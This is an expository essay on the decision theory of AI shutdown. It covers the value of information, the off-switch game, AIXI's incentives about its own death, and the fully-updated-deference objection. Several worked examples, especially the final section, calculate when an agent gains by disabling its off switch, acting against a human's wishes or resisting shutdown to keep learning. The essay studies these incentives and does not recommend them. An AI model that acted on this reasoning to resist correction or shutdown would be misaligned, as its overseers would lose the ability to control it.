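# When Bayesian agents have reason to pause or shut themselves down

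## When a lower estimate of value makes stopping the best choice

A Bayesian agent starts with a set of probabilities, called its prior, and revises them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. If such an agent is unsure what is valuable, evidence can lower its estimate of what its own actions are worth, and pausing or shutting down may then become its best choice.

Take one that is running a project and is unsure whether the goal behind it is the right one. It ranks its options by expected utility, the average utility of each option weighted by those probabilities. Write $A$ for the set of things it can do while it stays on, $U(a,\theta)$ for the utility of option $a$ when $\theta$ is the truth about what is valuable, $D$ for the evidence so far, and $u_{\text{off}}$ for the off value, the utility the agent assigns to being shut down. Stopping is its best choice when

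$$\max_{a\in A}\ \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta)\mid D] \;<\; u_{\text{off}}.$$

This is ordinary expected-utility maximisation with the option of being off singled out. The left side is a maximum, so every running option has to look worse than being off, and a low estimate for the current plan alone isn't enough. The number on the right comes from the designer, or from a convention that nobody thought about.

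Suppose running is worth +10 if the agent's goal is right and −20 if it is wrong, and being off is worth 0. For now, running is the agent's only option while on. If $p$ is the probability that the goal is right, running has expected utility $10p-20(1-p)=30p-20$. The agent starts at $p=0.8$, so running is worth 4 and it runs. Running and being off are equally good at $p=2/3$.

Now a warning, such as a customer complaint, may arrive, with probability 0.1 if the goal is right and 0.6 if it is wrong. The overall probability of a warning is $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.6=0.2$. Cases where the goal is right contribute 0.08 of this, so the posterior (updated) probability that the goal is right is $0.08/0.2=0.4$ after a warning. If no warning arrives, it is $0.72/0.8=0.9$.

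| | Probability that the goal is right | Value of running | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any news | 0.8 | +4 | run |
| After a warning | 0.4 | −8 | stop |
| After no warning | 0.9 | +7 | run |

The agent starts at odds of 4 to 1 that the goal is right and breaks even at 2 to 1, so it stops only if the evidence is more than twice as likely under a wrong goal as under a right one. The warning above is six times as likely under a wrong goal, so the agent stops. A weaker warning, with probability 0.4 if the goal is right and 0.6 if it is wrong, lowers the probability that the goal is right only to about 0.73. Running is still worth 1.8, so the agent continues as before despite its lower estimate.

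Whether a warning stops the agent also depends on what it observed earlier. If successive looks are independent given the truth about the goal, each silence multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. After two silences the odds are about 20 to 1, and a warning then lowers them to 3.4 to 1, which is still above break-even. The agent would now need a second warning before stopping, whereas one would have been enough at the outset.

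### Looking before acting

Suppose the agent can wait to see whether a warning comes before it commits itself. With probability 0.8 none comes and it runs, for 7. With probability 0.2 one comes and it stops, for 0. Looking first is therefore worth $0.8\times7=5.6$, against 4 for running at once, and a pause pays if it costs less than 1.6. (Certainty about the goal would be worth 4, since the agent would then run only when the goal was right, for $0.8\times10=8$. The imperfect warning delivers two-fifths of that.)

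By the agent's own lights, then, the look could only help. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds in general, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a compact version of the argument. An agent must choose one of a finite set of acts, either now or after a free observation that will have exactly one of several results $E$. If it will update by Bayes' rule and then take the best act, then

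$$\sum_E p(E)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid E] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)].$$

To prove this, let $a^*$ be the act that is best now. After any result $E$, the best act does at least as well as $a^*$, because $a^*$ is still available. If we multiply both sides of this inequality by $p(E)$ and sum over the results, the left side becomes the value of looking first and the right side becomes the value of $a^*$ today, so looking first is at least as good as choosing $a^*$ now.

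The inequality is strict when some result with positive probability would make $a^*$ no longer the best act. In the example, a warning would make running no longer the best act, so the gain is the probability of a warning times the loss it averts, $0.2\times8=1.6$. With the weak warning, running stays best whatever the result, so looking is worth nothing. An agent has reason to pause for evidence that might change its mind about what to do, and not all evidence relevant to its goal could do that.

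Others saw this before Good. Skyrms found one version in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s and another in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) adds a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

The result holds only if looking takes no time, money or other resources and leaves the situation unchanged. (In Skyrms's counterexample, a film comedian who has to keep a match dry lights it to check, which uses it up.) The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. Each of these conditions can fail, and Neth (2025) stresses in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that they can fail for AI agents in particular.

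### Delay before an irreversible choice

The case for a pause is strongest when the action the agent would otherwise take is irreversible. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published this argument for land use in 1974, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates it in its simplest form. A planner can preserve or develop a tract of land in each of two periods, and development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the planner learns the later benefits of preserving, $B_{\text{keep}}$, and of developing, $B_{\text{build}}$. A planner who preserved the land in the first period can then choose the better use, so the expected later benefit of preserving at first is $\mathbb{E}[\max(B_{\text{keep}},B_{\text{build}})]$. A planner who considers only the average benefit of each use would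 value it at $\max(\mathbb{E}[B_{\text{keep}}],\mathbb{E}[B_{\text{build}}])$. The first quantity is always at least as large as the second, for the same mathematical reason as in Good's theorem, and the difference is the option value of delay.

Building at once is worth the same whether or not the planner accounts for the information to come, so a planner who ignores that information can err only by building too soon. This result does not require risk aversion, since Fisher derives it with benefits measured in money.

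Bernanke (1980) applies the same idea to firms in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*. Under his rule, a firm should commit to an irreversible project only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the next period's news will reveal the commitment as a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. In the worked example, that probability is 0.2 and the size is 8, so the agent should be willing to accept a loss of up to 1.6 to delay.

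Under Bernanke's rule, the size of the possible gain doesn't affect whether to wait. If the value of running after silence rises from 7 to 70, running at once is worth 54.4 and looking first is worth 56, so the gap is still 1.6. Bernanke remarks that a project of arbitrarily large present value may deserve deferral while one of small value should go ahead. But the rule gives confident, ambitious agents as much reason to pause as others only if the loss from delay stays fixed as the stakes rise. If delay instead takes a fraction of the project's value, an agent will give up as much as 29 per cent to look first when the value of running after silence is 7, but less than 3 per cent when it is 70.

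Option value corrects an analysis that ignored future information, so an agent that has compared 5.6 with 4 has already counted it and should not add it again. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, agree with the economist A. M. Freeman that option value is a correction of this kind, though they reject his claim that it can be negative. They also quote Arrow and Fisher's point that an irreversible act may still be the right one. Irreversibility lowers the benefit of acting, and the agent then weighs that lower benefit in the usual way.

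The same paper also considers a case that matters more here, where information comes only from acting. An oil company finds out whether a field holds oil in commercial quantities by drilling exploratory wells, and it learns nothing by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann agree that the case for some development is stronger in such cases. If a trial run in the example is a tenth of the project at a tenth of the stakes, and the warning can appear only during the trial, then the trial is worth 0.4 on average. The other nine-tenths, which the agent decides on once it knows whether the warning appeared, are worth $0.9\times5.6=5.04$. The total of 5.44 is better than running the whole project without that information, and better than any pause in which the agent learns nothing. Uncertainty about the goal can therefore be a reason to start cautiously as well as a reason to hold off. Fisher and Hanemann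 thought that the relevant knowledge about environmental harms usually comes from separate research, so waiting does bring information. Whether an agent can learn about its goal without pursuing it is also an empirical question, and the answer will differ from task to task.

There is also a limit to how far the economists' result generalises. In Henry's version, someone who expects more information before choosing again will take a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, report that their human subjects' choices strongly supported this. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, show that the result depends heavily on the assumption that later choices can't reverse the first one at any cost. If reversal is possible and adjustment costs are smooth, the prospect of better information can push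 the first choice either way. In their version of Arrow and Fisher's model, about felling a forest, the direction depends on the third derivatives of the cost functions. They suggest that a decision-maker who will know more later can more safely make choices that raise the cost of later mistakes. Information still has value in these models, but expecting more evidence is no longer enough reason to do less now. The same applies to an agent that can adjust how hard it runs and undo its work at a cost.

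### Why shutdown needs more than pausing does

All of this supports holding back much more strongly than it supports shutdown, in which the agent stops operating and cannot decide for itself to resume. The models tend to obscure this difference. Bernanke's investor has a do-nothing option worth zero and stays in business. In the off-switch game, a robot may act, switch itself off or wait for a human's verdict, and Neth's presentation treats doing nothing and switching off as the same move, with payoff 0. That is enough for analyzing whether the robot should go ahead, but it can't show why the robot should prefer being off to sitting idle.

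The following argument is derived here from the stopping rule and does not rest on a published theorem. An agent can stop by idling, which means staying on and doing nothing while keeping the power to resume, or by shutting down. Suppose that idling itself loses no value, that the agent can rely on itself to choose well later, and that the rest of the world carries on the same way in both cases. Then an agent that stays on can produce the same outcome as shutdown by never acting again, so its best policy while on is worth at least as much as being off. Shutdown is therefore at best equally good, and it is worse if there is any real chance that later evidence would make running worthwhile again.

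In the example, the agent's posterior after the warning is 0.4, and running is worth −8. Suppose the agent can take two more looks of the same kind. One silence raises the posterior to 0.6, which is still below break-even. A second raises it to 0.77, where running is worth 3.14. The chance of two silences is 0.42, so staying on for both looks is worth $0.42\times3.14$, or 1.32, while shutting down is worth 0. The option value of delay now counts against shutdown, because shutdown is the irreversible step.

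An agent may also have a better option than idling. If it has a modest alternative worth +1 whether or not the original goal is right, it should switch to that alternative after the warning. An agent that loses confidence in its plan usually has a reason to change plans.

For shutdown to come out strictly ahead, one of the three suppositions has to give way.

The first assumption is that the agent loses nothing by idling. Staying on may use power, money and people's attention, and may leave the system open to theft or misuse. If the fixed loss from staying on through both looks exceeds 1.32, the agent does best to shut down.

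The agent may also expect its own later choices to be bad. For example, it may fear a fault that would set it running again whatever the evidence showed. Running regardless is worth −8, so if the fault has probability $q$, staying on is worth $1.32(1-q)-8q$, which is negative once $q$ passes about 0.14. Shutting down is then the better choice, and it works as a commitment, the way a drinker might hand over the car keys early in the evening. Such an agent violates a condition of Good's theorem, since it isn't certain that it will use what it learns.

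The last possibility is that people do better with the agent off. They might then install a corrected system, or stop relying on the agent's output and look for themselves. If that is worth 3 to the agent's utility, being off beats 1.32. This requires that staying on would interfere with what people would otherwise do. If they merely knew better than the agent, it could stay on, ask them and do as they said.

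The warning leads the agent to pause instead of continuing to run. To prefer shutting down, the agent also needs a belief about operating costs, its own reliability or other people, and a low opinion of the goal does not by itself give it any of these beliefs.

### What being off is worth

Everything above set the off value at 0. Suppose a designer keeps it there but adds 9 to the utility of running, whether the goal is right or wrong. A bonus for each completed job might do this without the designer noticing. Running is now worth +19 if the goal is right and −11 if it is wrong. After the warning, its expected utility is $0.4\times19-0.6\times11=+1$ instead of −8, so the agent keeps running. The break-even probability that the goal is right has dropped from 0.67 to 0.37. The warning is still equally strong evidence of a wrong goal, but a single warning of that strength can no longer stop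 the agent, so checking for one before starting has no value. If the designer subtracts 5 instead of adding 9, running has an expected utility of −1 at the outset, so the agent prefers being off before it sees any evidence.

Adding the 9 to both sides would not have changed the choice, which depends only on the difference in value between running and being off. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. If an agent's utility depends on the state of the world, the value of being off is its estimate of how things will go after it shuts down, which may differ depending on whether its goal was right. If an agent collects rewards that stop when it shuts down, someone has to assign a value to receiving none, though the formalism may supply a default.

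In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) work out such a case for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI keeps a weighted mixture of every environment that a program could in a certain sense approximate, with more prior weight on those with shorter descriptions. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule and picks actions to maximise the total discounted reward it expects. Its environment models are semimeasures, in which the probabilities of the next observation may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it gets no further observations and takes no further actions.

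The missing probability multiplies no reward, so it contributes nothing to the expected total. The agent's values are provably the same as if death were a state that it could never leave and that always paid 0. That zero was not a design choice, and it stays fixed when the rewards shift, so the sign of the rewards determines whether the agent avoids death or seeks it. The proofs concern AIμ, a relative of AIXI that knows its true environment. If all rewards are non-negative and some action has a value other than 0, AIμ avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore changes death from the worst outcome to the best. In standard reinforcement learning, the same shift would leave behaviour unchanged.

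Both theorems are extreme cases of the stopping rule with the off value set to 0. If rewards could be positive or negative, certain death would be AIμ's best choice exactly when every other action had negative value. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent's estimate of its future can fall very low but never reaches zero, so no evidence can give it a reason to stop. The agent has a reason to stop even without evidence if all rewards are negative. Doubt about the goal plays no part in either decision.

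Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reward range could serve as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, without anyone specifying a trigger. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and that a relatively safe way for it to end itself is hard to design. They also warn that AIXI is incomputable and that agents that can be built may behave differently.

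Their other main result is about learning. An agent can weigh the hypothesis that its environment carries some risk of death against one that is identical except that the risk is gone. Each time the agent survives a step that could have killed it under the risky hypothesis, the odds shift towards the safe one, and they never shift back. If the risky hypothesis puts the danger at 10 per cent a step, 22 steps of survival take the agent from even odds to about ten to one in favour of safety. This happens even when the risky hypothesis is true, because only the agent's death could count in its favour, and the agent learns nothing from that. Along the path AIXI actually takes, its estimate of the chance of dying on the next step tends to zero.

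Here the agent grows more confident that it is safe, which is separate from confidence that its goal is right. In the worked example, silence made the agent harder to stop, but further warnings could always bring it back below break-even. An agent whose only evidence of danger would be its own destruction gets no warnings. Martin and colleagues add the qualification that an agent loses its doubts only if it takes risks and survives them. An agent that never jumps off a cliff, for example, has no survived jumps to learn from, so it goes on believing that a jump might kill it.

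## The case that uncertainty makes an agent accept shutdown

So far the agent has had only its own evidence. Its position changes when a person who knows more about the goal than the agent does can switch it off.

The usual worry is that an agent will stop a person from switching it off. It needs no survival instinct to do this, because it can't finish any task while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces this worry to the assumption that the agent is certain of its objective. If the agent is instead unsure what the person it works for wants, her reaching for the switch is evidence that its plan is bad for her. That gives the agent a reason to leave the switch working.

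Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why a designer would want a machine to have such doubts. The objectives people write down are often incomplete or wrong, and a more capable system is better at exploiting the gap between what they wrote and what they meant. A system that treats its objective as uncertain can learn about that gap from the people it works for.

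### The game

The off-switch game is an assistance game. Hadfield-Menell described assistance games on AXRP (2021), an AI safety research podcast, as decision problems in which two players, a human and an AI system, share the human's goal. The human knows the goal, and the system has to learn about it through their interactions.

In the off-switch game, a robot is considering one action, which is worth $U$ to the human. She knows $U$ and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first, and it has three options:

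- It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the switch. The payoff is $U$.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then allows it, for $U$, or switches the robot off, for 0.

Both players receive the same payoff. Write $\pi(U)$ for the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$. Waiting is then worth $\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)U]$, and without asking, the robot can get the better of $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and 0. The incentive to wait is the difference:

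$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

Waiting can be better than both acting and switching off only if the human's decision is connected to $U$. If lightning hit the switch with a fixed probability, the action would go ahead with some probability $p$ regardless of $U$, and waiting would be worth $p\,\mathbb{E}[U]$. This lies between 0, the value of switching off, and $\mathbb{E}[U]$, the value of acting, so waiting could never beat the better of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that an earlier model of shutdown, by Nate Soares and colleagues, has essentially this structure, and that this is why the best result available there was a robot indifferent to its switch.

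"The Off-Switch Game" also explains why uncertainty about utility had attracted little attention in AI. In a standard planning problem, an agent can replace its distribution over reward functions with the average and behave exactly as before, but only if it can't learn anything more about the reward. A robot that used the average in the off-switch game might value its plan at +10 and so count a shutdown as a loss of 10.

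### A human who never errs

Suppose the human is rational, meaning she allows the action when $U\ge 0$ and stops it otherwise. Waiting is then worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$.

Compared with acting at once, waiting gains $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\mathbb{E}[U]=\mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]$, which is the average loss that the human prevents. Compared with switching off, it gains $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, the average benefit that she lets through. The incentive to wait is the smaller of these two gains:

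$$\Delta=\min\{\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)],\ \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]\}\ \ge\ 0.$$

Neither gain can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot gives some probability to both $U>0$ and $U<0$, both gains are positive and waiting is strictly best. This is Theorem 1 of the paper. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the reasoning matches the theorem on the value of information, because the human's decision gives the robot a free observation of whether $U$ is positive or negative.

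The agent in the earlier example gains 10 by running if its goal is right and loses 20 if it is wrong. Suppose it can now ask a human who knows which is the case. At the outset, when the goal has a 0.8 probability of being right, asking is worth $0.8\times10=8$, twice as much as running. After the warning lowers that probability to 0.4, the agent would stop if it were alone, but asking is worth $0.4\times10=4$, so it asks. Losing confidence in its plan gives this agent a reason to consult someone who knows, and it would lose the chance to do so if it shut itself down.

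Deferring is also less fragile than the rule by which the agent stops on its own. With the careless bonus of 9 that kept the agent running after the warning, running is worth only 1 and asking is worth $0.4\times19=7.6$, so the agent still asks, provided that the human still judges by the original goal and stops the agent when that goal is wrong. Only a bonus above 20 would remove the incentive to ask, because the agent would then assign running a positive value even when its goal was wrong.

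Russell, who co-wrote the paper, gives a more everyday example in his book *Human Compatible*, and Neth works through the numbers. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value to her between −40 and 60. Its average value is therefore 10, so Rob would book if it couldn't ask. If Rob does ask, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise Rob does nothing. Asking is therefore worth $0.6\times30=18$, and the incentive to wait is the 8 by which this exceeds the value of booking without asking. This equals the expected loss that Alice prevents, because there is a 40 per cent chance that she rejects the booking, and the bookings she rejects would be worth −20 to her on average.

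If the range runs from −60 to 40, booking is worth −10 on average, and Rob would not book if it couldn't ask. Asking is worth $0.4\times20=8$, so the incentive is again 8. Here the human corrects the robot by letting it go ahead with something it would have abandoned.

The theorem holds however confident the robot is, but the incentive to ask shrinks as its confidence grows. Neth shifts the range to between −10 and 90, which makes Rob 90 per cent sure that Alice wants the hotel. Booking outright is now worth 40 and asking 40.5. Rob should still ask, but if interrupting Alice reduces the value of asking by more than 0.5, he should book outright. Even a small chance that her answer is misleading can have the same effect.

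### A human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car with a toddler alone inside to show that a machine should sometimes not defer to a human. The toddler should not have an off switch, because the car has little doubt that its task is to drive safely to preschool, and the toddler can't judge whether something is wrong. In the dissertation, Hadfield-Menell makes the related point that a robot must sometimes deviate from a human's orders if it is to perform better than she would.

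To model mistakes, the paper assumes a human who errs more often when less is at stake:

$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}.$$

A small $\beta$ makes her almost perfectly rational, and a very large one turns her decision into a coin toss. The paper also takes the robot's belief about $U$ to be Gaussian (a bell curve), with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Theorem 2 then splits the incentive to wait into two parts:

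$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$, the rate at which the human becomes more willing to allow the action as its value rises. $C$ is the event that the human corrects the robot, overriding what it would have done by itself.

The proof uses a standard identity for Gaussian variables, $\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)U]=\mu\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)]+\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]$. The left side is the value of waiting, and the last step is to subtract the value of the robot's best alternative.

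- If $\mu\ge0$, the alternative is to act, for $\mu$. Subtracting it leaves $\sigma^2\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-\mu(1-\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)])$. A correction now means that the human switches the robot off, which has probability $1-\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)]$.
- If $\mu<0$, the alternative is to switch off, for 0. What remains is $\sigma^2\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)]$. A correction now means that the human lets the action go ahead, which has probability $\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)]$.

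Both cases give the formula. (The proof sketch in the paper assigns the two cases the wrong way round, but the theorem itself is correct.)

The term $|\mu|\Pr(C)$ is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections came at random, and $\sigma^2\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]$ is the benefit of corrections that track $U$. This benefit grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's sensitivity to what is good for her. If she is on average more likely to block the action as it gets better, $\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]$ is negative and the robot should not wait. Waiting also has little benefit if she almost always gives the same answer, even if she means well, because her answer carries hardly any information.

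If the robot is certain of $U$, the variance is zero and the benefit disappears. Waiting is then no better or worse than making its own choice if the human is sure to decide as the robot would have. If the robot has any doubt about the human's judgement, it strictly prefers not to wait.

### Where the robot switches itself off

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state in their abstract that the robot has no incentive to switch itself off in this setting. This is true if the human is rational, because waiting is then worth at least 0 and switching off is worth exactly 0, but it can be false if the human is fallible. For example, if acting has an expected value of −1 and the human decides by coin toss whether to allow it, waiting is worth −0.5, so the robot switches itself off.

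The human doesn't have to be as bad as a coin toss. For the error model above, the boundary follows from comparing an action worth $u$ with one worth $-u$, for any positive $u$. The human is $e^{u/\beta}$ times as likely to allow the good action as the bad one. A robot with a negative mean considers the bad one more likely, by a factor of $e^{2|\mu|u/\sigma^2}$. If the first factor is larger, the expected gains from waiting outweigh the expected losses for every $u$, and if it is smaller they fall short for every $u$. Waiting therefore beats switching off exactly when

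$$\sigma^2>2\beta|\mu|.$$

The same condition determines whether the agent waits or acts when the mean is positive. The table shows the results for a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of −1 or +1.

| Human's error parameter $\beta$ | Incentive to wait | Robot with mean −1 | Robot with mean +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never errs) | +0.40 | waits | waits |
| 1 | +0.21 | waits | waits |
| 2 | 0 | indifferent between waiting and switching off | indifferent between waiting and acting |
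| 10 | −0.38 | switches itself off | acts without asking |
| Coin toss | −0.50 | switches itself off | acts without asking |

A human with $\beta=2$ decides wrongly 27 per cent of the time when 2 units are at stake and about 5 per cent of the time when 6 units are at stake. The robot gains nothing by consulting her, although her judgement is far better than chance.

The last two columns also show that self-shutdown and defiance have a common cause. The robot trusts its own estimate more than it trusts the human, so it stops when the estimate is low and proceeds against her wishes when the estimate is high. Designers who rely on such a robot to shut itself down will therefore also get defiance when it rates its plan highly.

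The paper's introduction is more careful than its abstract, limiting the result about preserving the switch to humans who are not too irrational. It also warns that an agent that doesn't treat a shutdown as evidence about its utility estimate may want to preserve itself or to switch itself off. Even then, the pessimistic robot prefers being off to sitting idle only if it has one of the further reasons given earlier.

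### Other beliefs and other kinds of mistake

Theorem 2 depends on Gaussian beliefs, and the table also depends on a particular model of human error. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) consider both assumptions unrealistic and try to remove them in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They model a fallible human as a rational player who maximises a randomly drawn utility function, which is either her true one or its exact opposite. This works because she has only two moves, so the wrong move is also the worst one for her. The game is then between two rational players, whose interests are opposed whenever the human is about to err.

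The robot's best move then depends on five numbers. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the action is good (worth at least 0), and let $p_-=1-p_+$. Let $e_+$ and $e_-$ be its average value when it is good and when it is bad, and let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be the probabilities that the human decides correctly in each case. Acting is worth $p_+e_++p_-e_-$, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth

$$p_+r_+e_+ + p_-(1-r_-)e_-.$$

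The first term comes from good actions the human allows, and the second from bad ones she fails to stop. Waiting is better than acting when the losses she prevents, $p_-r_-|e_-|$, exceed the gains she blocks, $p_+(1-r_+)e_+$. (The printed theorem has $r_-$ where the proof correctly has $1-r_-$, and the printed condition for preferring to act is also wrong.)

The formula applies to the worked example, where running is worth 10 or −20. Suppose the human has probability $r$ of correctly judging whether the goal is right or wrong.

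| | Value of running | Value of asking | The agent asks if $r$ exceeds | Otherwise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any news | +4 | $12r-4$ | 0.67 | runs |
| After a warning | −8 | $16r-12$ | 0.75 | stops |
| After no warning | +7 | $11r-2$ | 0.82 | runs |

After a warning, the agent defers to anyone who is right more than three-quarters of the time, and it stops without asking if the only person available is less reliable than that. The reliability it requires is lowest when its possible gains and losses, weighted by their probabilities, are equal. In that case, anyone who is right more than half the time is worth asking. The required reliability rises as the evidence more strongly favors either acting or stopping.

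The proof of the generalisation reduces the human's behaviour to two numbers, so it has to assume that her error rate depends only on whether the action is good or bad, not on how good or bad it is. This assumption holds in the worked example, where only two values are possible, but fails for the error model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which the human makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. For the robot with mean −1, standard deviation 2 and $\beta=2$, waiting is worth exactly 0, but putting the human's average error rates into the formula gives about −0.15, so the robot would wrongly switch itself off. The original definition of $\Delta$ doesn't need this assumption, which makes it the safer starting point when the stakes affect how carefully people decide.

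### The price of too much uncertainty

Giving a robot more uncertainty than the evidence warrants can make it more deferential, but it can also lead to worse outcomes if the human makes mistakes. With a single possible action and a human who never errs, the extra uncertainty is harmless because waiting is already the robot's best choice. Suppose instead that the human is fallible, with $\beta=2$, and the action is worth 1 on average with a true standard deviation of 1. The robot waits only if the variance in its beliefs is above 4, so a robot with accurate beliefs acts and achieves an average value of 1. If the designer programs in a standard deviation of 3, the robot waits. The human then blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, and the average value falls to about 0.73.

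Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine this trade-off with a designer who builds a robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows the distribution of utilities across customers, and each customer gives a noisy estimate of her own utility. The designer can keep the robot uncertain by telling it that these estimates are noisier than they are. In their calculations, the robot produces the most value on average when it is as uncertain as Bayes' rule would leave it. With more uncertainty than that, its incentive to wait keeps growing but the value it produces falls.

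The loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. The human in this game can only accept or refuse what the robot proposes, and a robot that has no idea what she wants can't tell which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer that an incentive to accept oversight will be harder to maintain as AI systems face more complex decisions.

"The Off-Switch Game" advises designers to represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. If designers follow this advice, the robot's incentive to wait has to shrink as it legitimately learns what people want. The model also makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information about $U$. The paper acknowledges that a robot with other sources might do better to disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

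## The case that the incentive ends once the agent has learned enough

In the off-switch game, the robot defers because the human knows something it doesn't. Critics point out that the robot can learn what she knows, and then has no informational reason to let her decide. They call this the problem of fully updated deference.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, raised this objection to the work on assistance games at Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and includes a short written debate between Yudkowsky and Russell.

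### The missing option

In the article's example, an AI has three equally likely theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, which almost rules out blue. The AI could now guess which of the other two people want, make half red paperclips and half yellow staples, or let the programmer switch it off.

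Suppose that serving the right theory in full is worth 1 and serving a wrong one is worth 0. With two equally likely theories, guessing and splitting are both worth 0.5. If the AI accepts shutdown, people will pursue what they want by themselves, which the AI values at $v$. Shutdown is better if $v>0.5$, or if $v>1/n$ when $n$ equally likely theories remain. With a million theories, people need to achieve only slightly more than a millionth of what the AI could achieve if it knew the target. The case for deference is therefore most attractive when the AI is very uncertain, because it should then hand over to almost anyone who knows better.

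But the AI can also refuse to be shut down, find out which theory is right, and then act on it. If learning lowers the value by $c$, this option is worth $1-c$, so shutdown is best only if $v$ also exceeds $1-c$. This condition depends on the number of theories only insofar as more theories take longer to tell apart. Greater uncertainty makes guessing worse, but it doesn't make people better at serving the target than an agent that has learned the target.

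Yudkowsky says in the debate that an agent stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining doubts, which can happen while it is still far from certain. The agent can foresee that point, so it has a reason to protect itself now, even before it has finished learning.

Designers can't easily preserve the incentive to defer by making the target impossible to learn. The agent prefers human decisions only if it believes they reflect the target, and in that case it can learn about the target from them. If no observation could resolve its remaining uncertainty, it averages over the possible targets and behaves as if it had a fixed goal.

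### How soon deference ends

The off-switch game shows the same decline. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the robot's incentive to wait against the spread of its beliefs about the action's value, and the incentive falls to zero as the spread does. For a mean of +1 and a human who never errs, their formula gives these values:

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Incentive to wait |
|---|---|
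| 2 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.0042 |
| 0.25 | 0.000002 |

The incentive shrinks much faster than the agent's uncertainty, so slight human fallibility is enough to end it. When 1 unit is at stake, the condition derived earlier, $\sigma^2>2\beta|\mu|$, implies that a human with $\beta=0.1$ loses her influence once the standard deviation falls below about 0.45, even though she makes the wrong decision only once in about 22,000 cases.

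Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source of information can do better by disabling the switch, and the worked example can show when. After a warning, the agent assigns a probability of 0.4 to its goal being right. Running is worth +10 if the goal is right and −20 if it is wrong. A human who judges the goal correctly 80 per cent of the time can veto the run. Suppose the agent can also study on its own whether the goal is right, for instance by reading what people have written, and that its errors are independent of the human's.

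| Reliability of the agent's own study | Study, then decide alone | Study, then submit to her veto |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 2.40 | 2.64 |
| 0.99 | 3.84 | 3.14 |
| 1.00 | 4.00 | 3.20 |

At 0.90, the agent is already a better judge than she is, but it still does best to leave the switch alone because her veto catches some of its mistakes. Above about 0.92, her objection is still evidence against running, but it no longer outweighs a favourable study. Good's theorem implies that free evidence such as her opinion can't make the agent worse off, but it gives the agent no reason to let her make the final decision.

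### Pausing to learn and staying open to correction

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown by the people in charge without resisting or manipulating them. An agent that is still learning can look fully corrigible because it asks questions, avoids drastic steps and changes its plans when people object. It differs from a corrigible agent when someone wants to shut it down before it has finished learning.

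Suppose the same human reaches for the switch before the agent has begun its study. The agent takes this as evidence and lowers its probability that the goal is right from 0.4 to 0.14. Running is now worth −15.7, so the agent agrees with her that it should not run. But it still has a reason to resist shutdown. Accepting shutdown is worth 0, whereas blocking the switch, carrying out a study with a reliability of 0.99 and running only if the result is favourable has an expected value of 1.24. If she had asked only for a pause and let the agent study in the meantime, it would have had no reason to resist.

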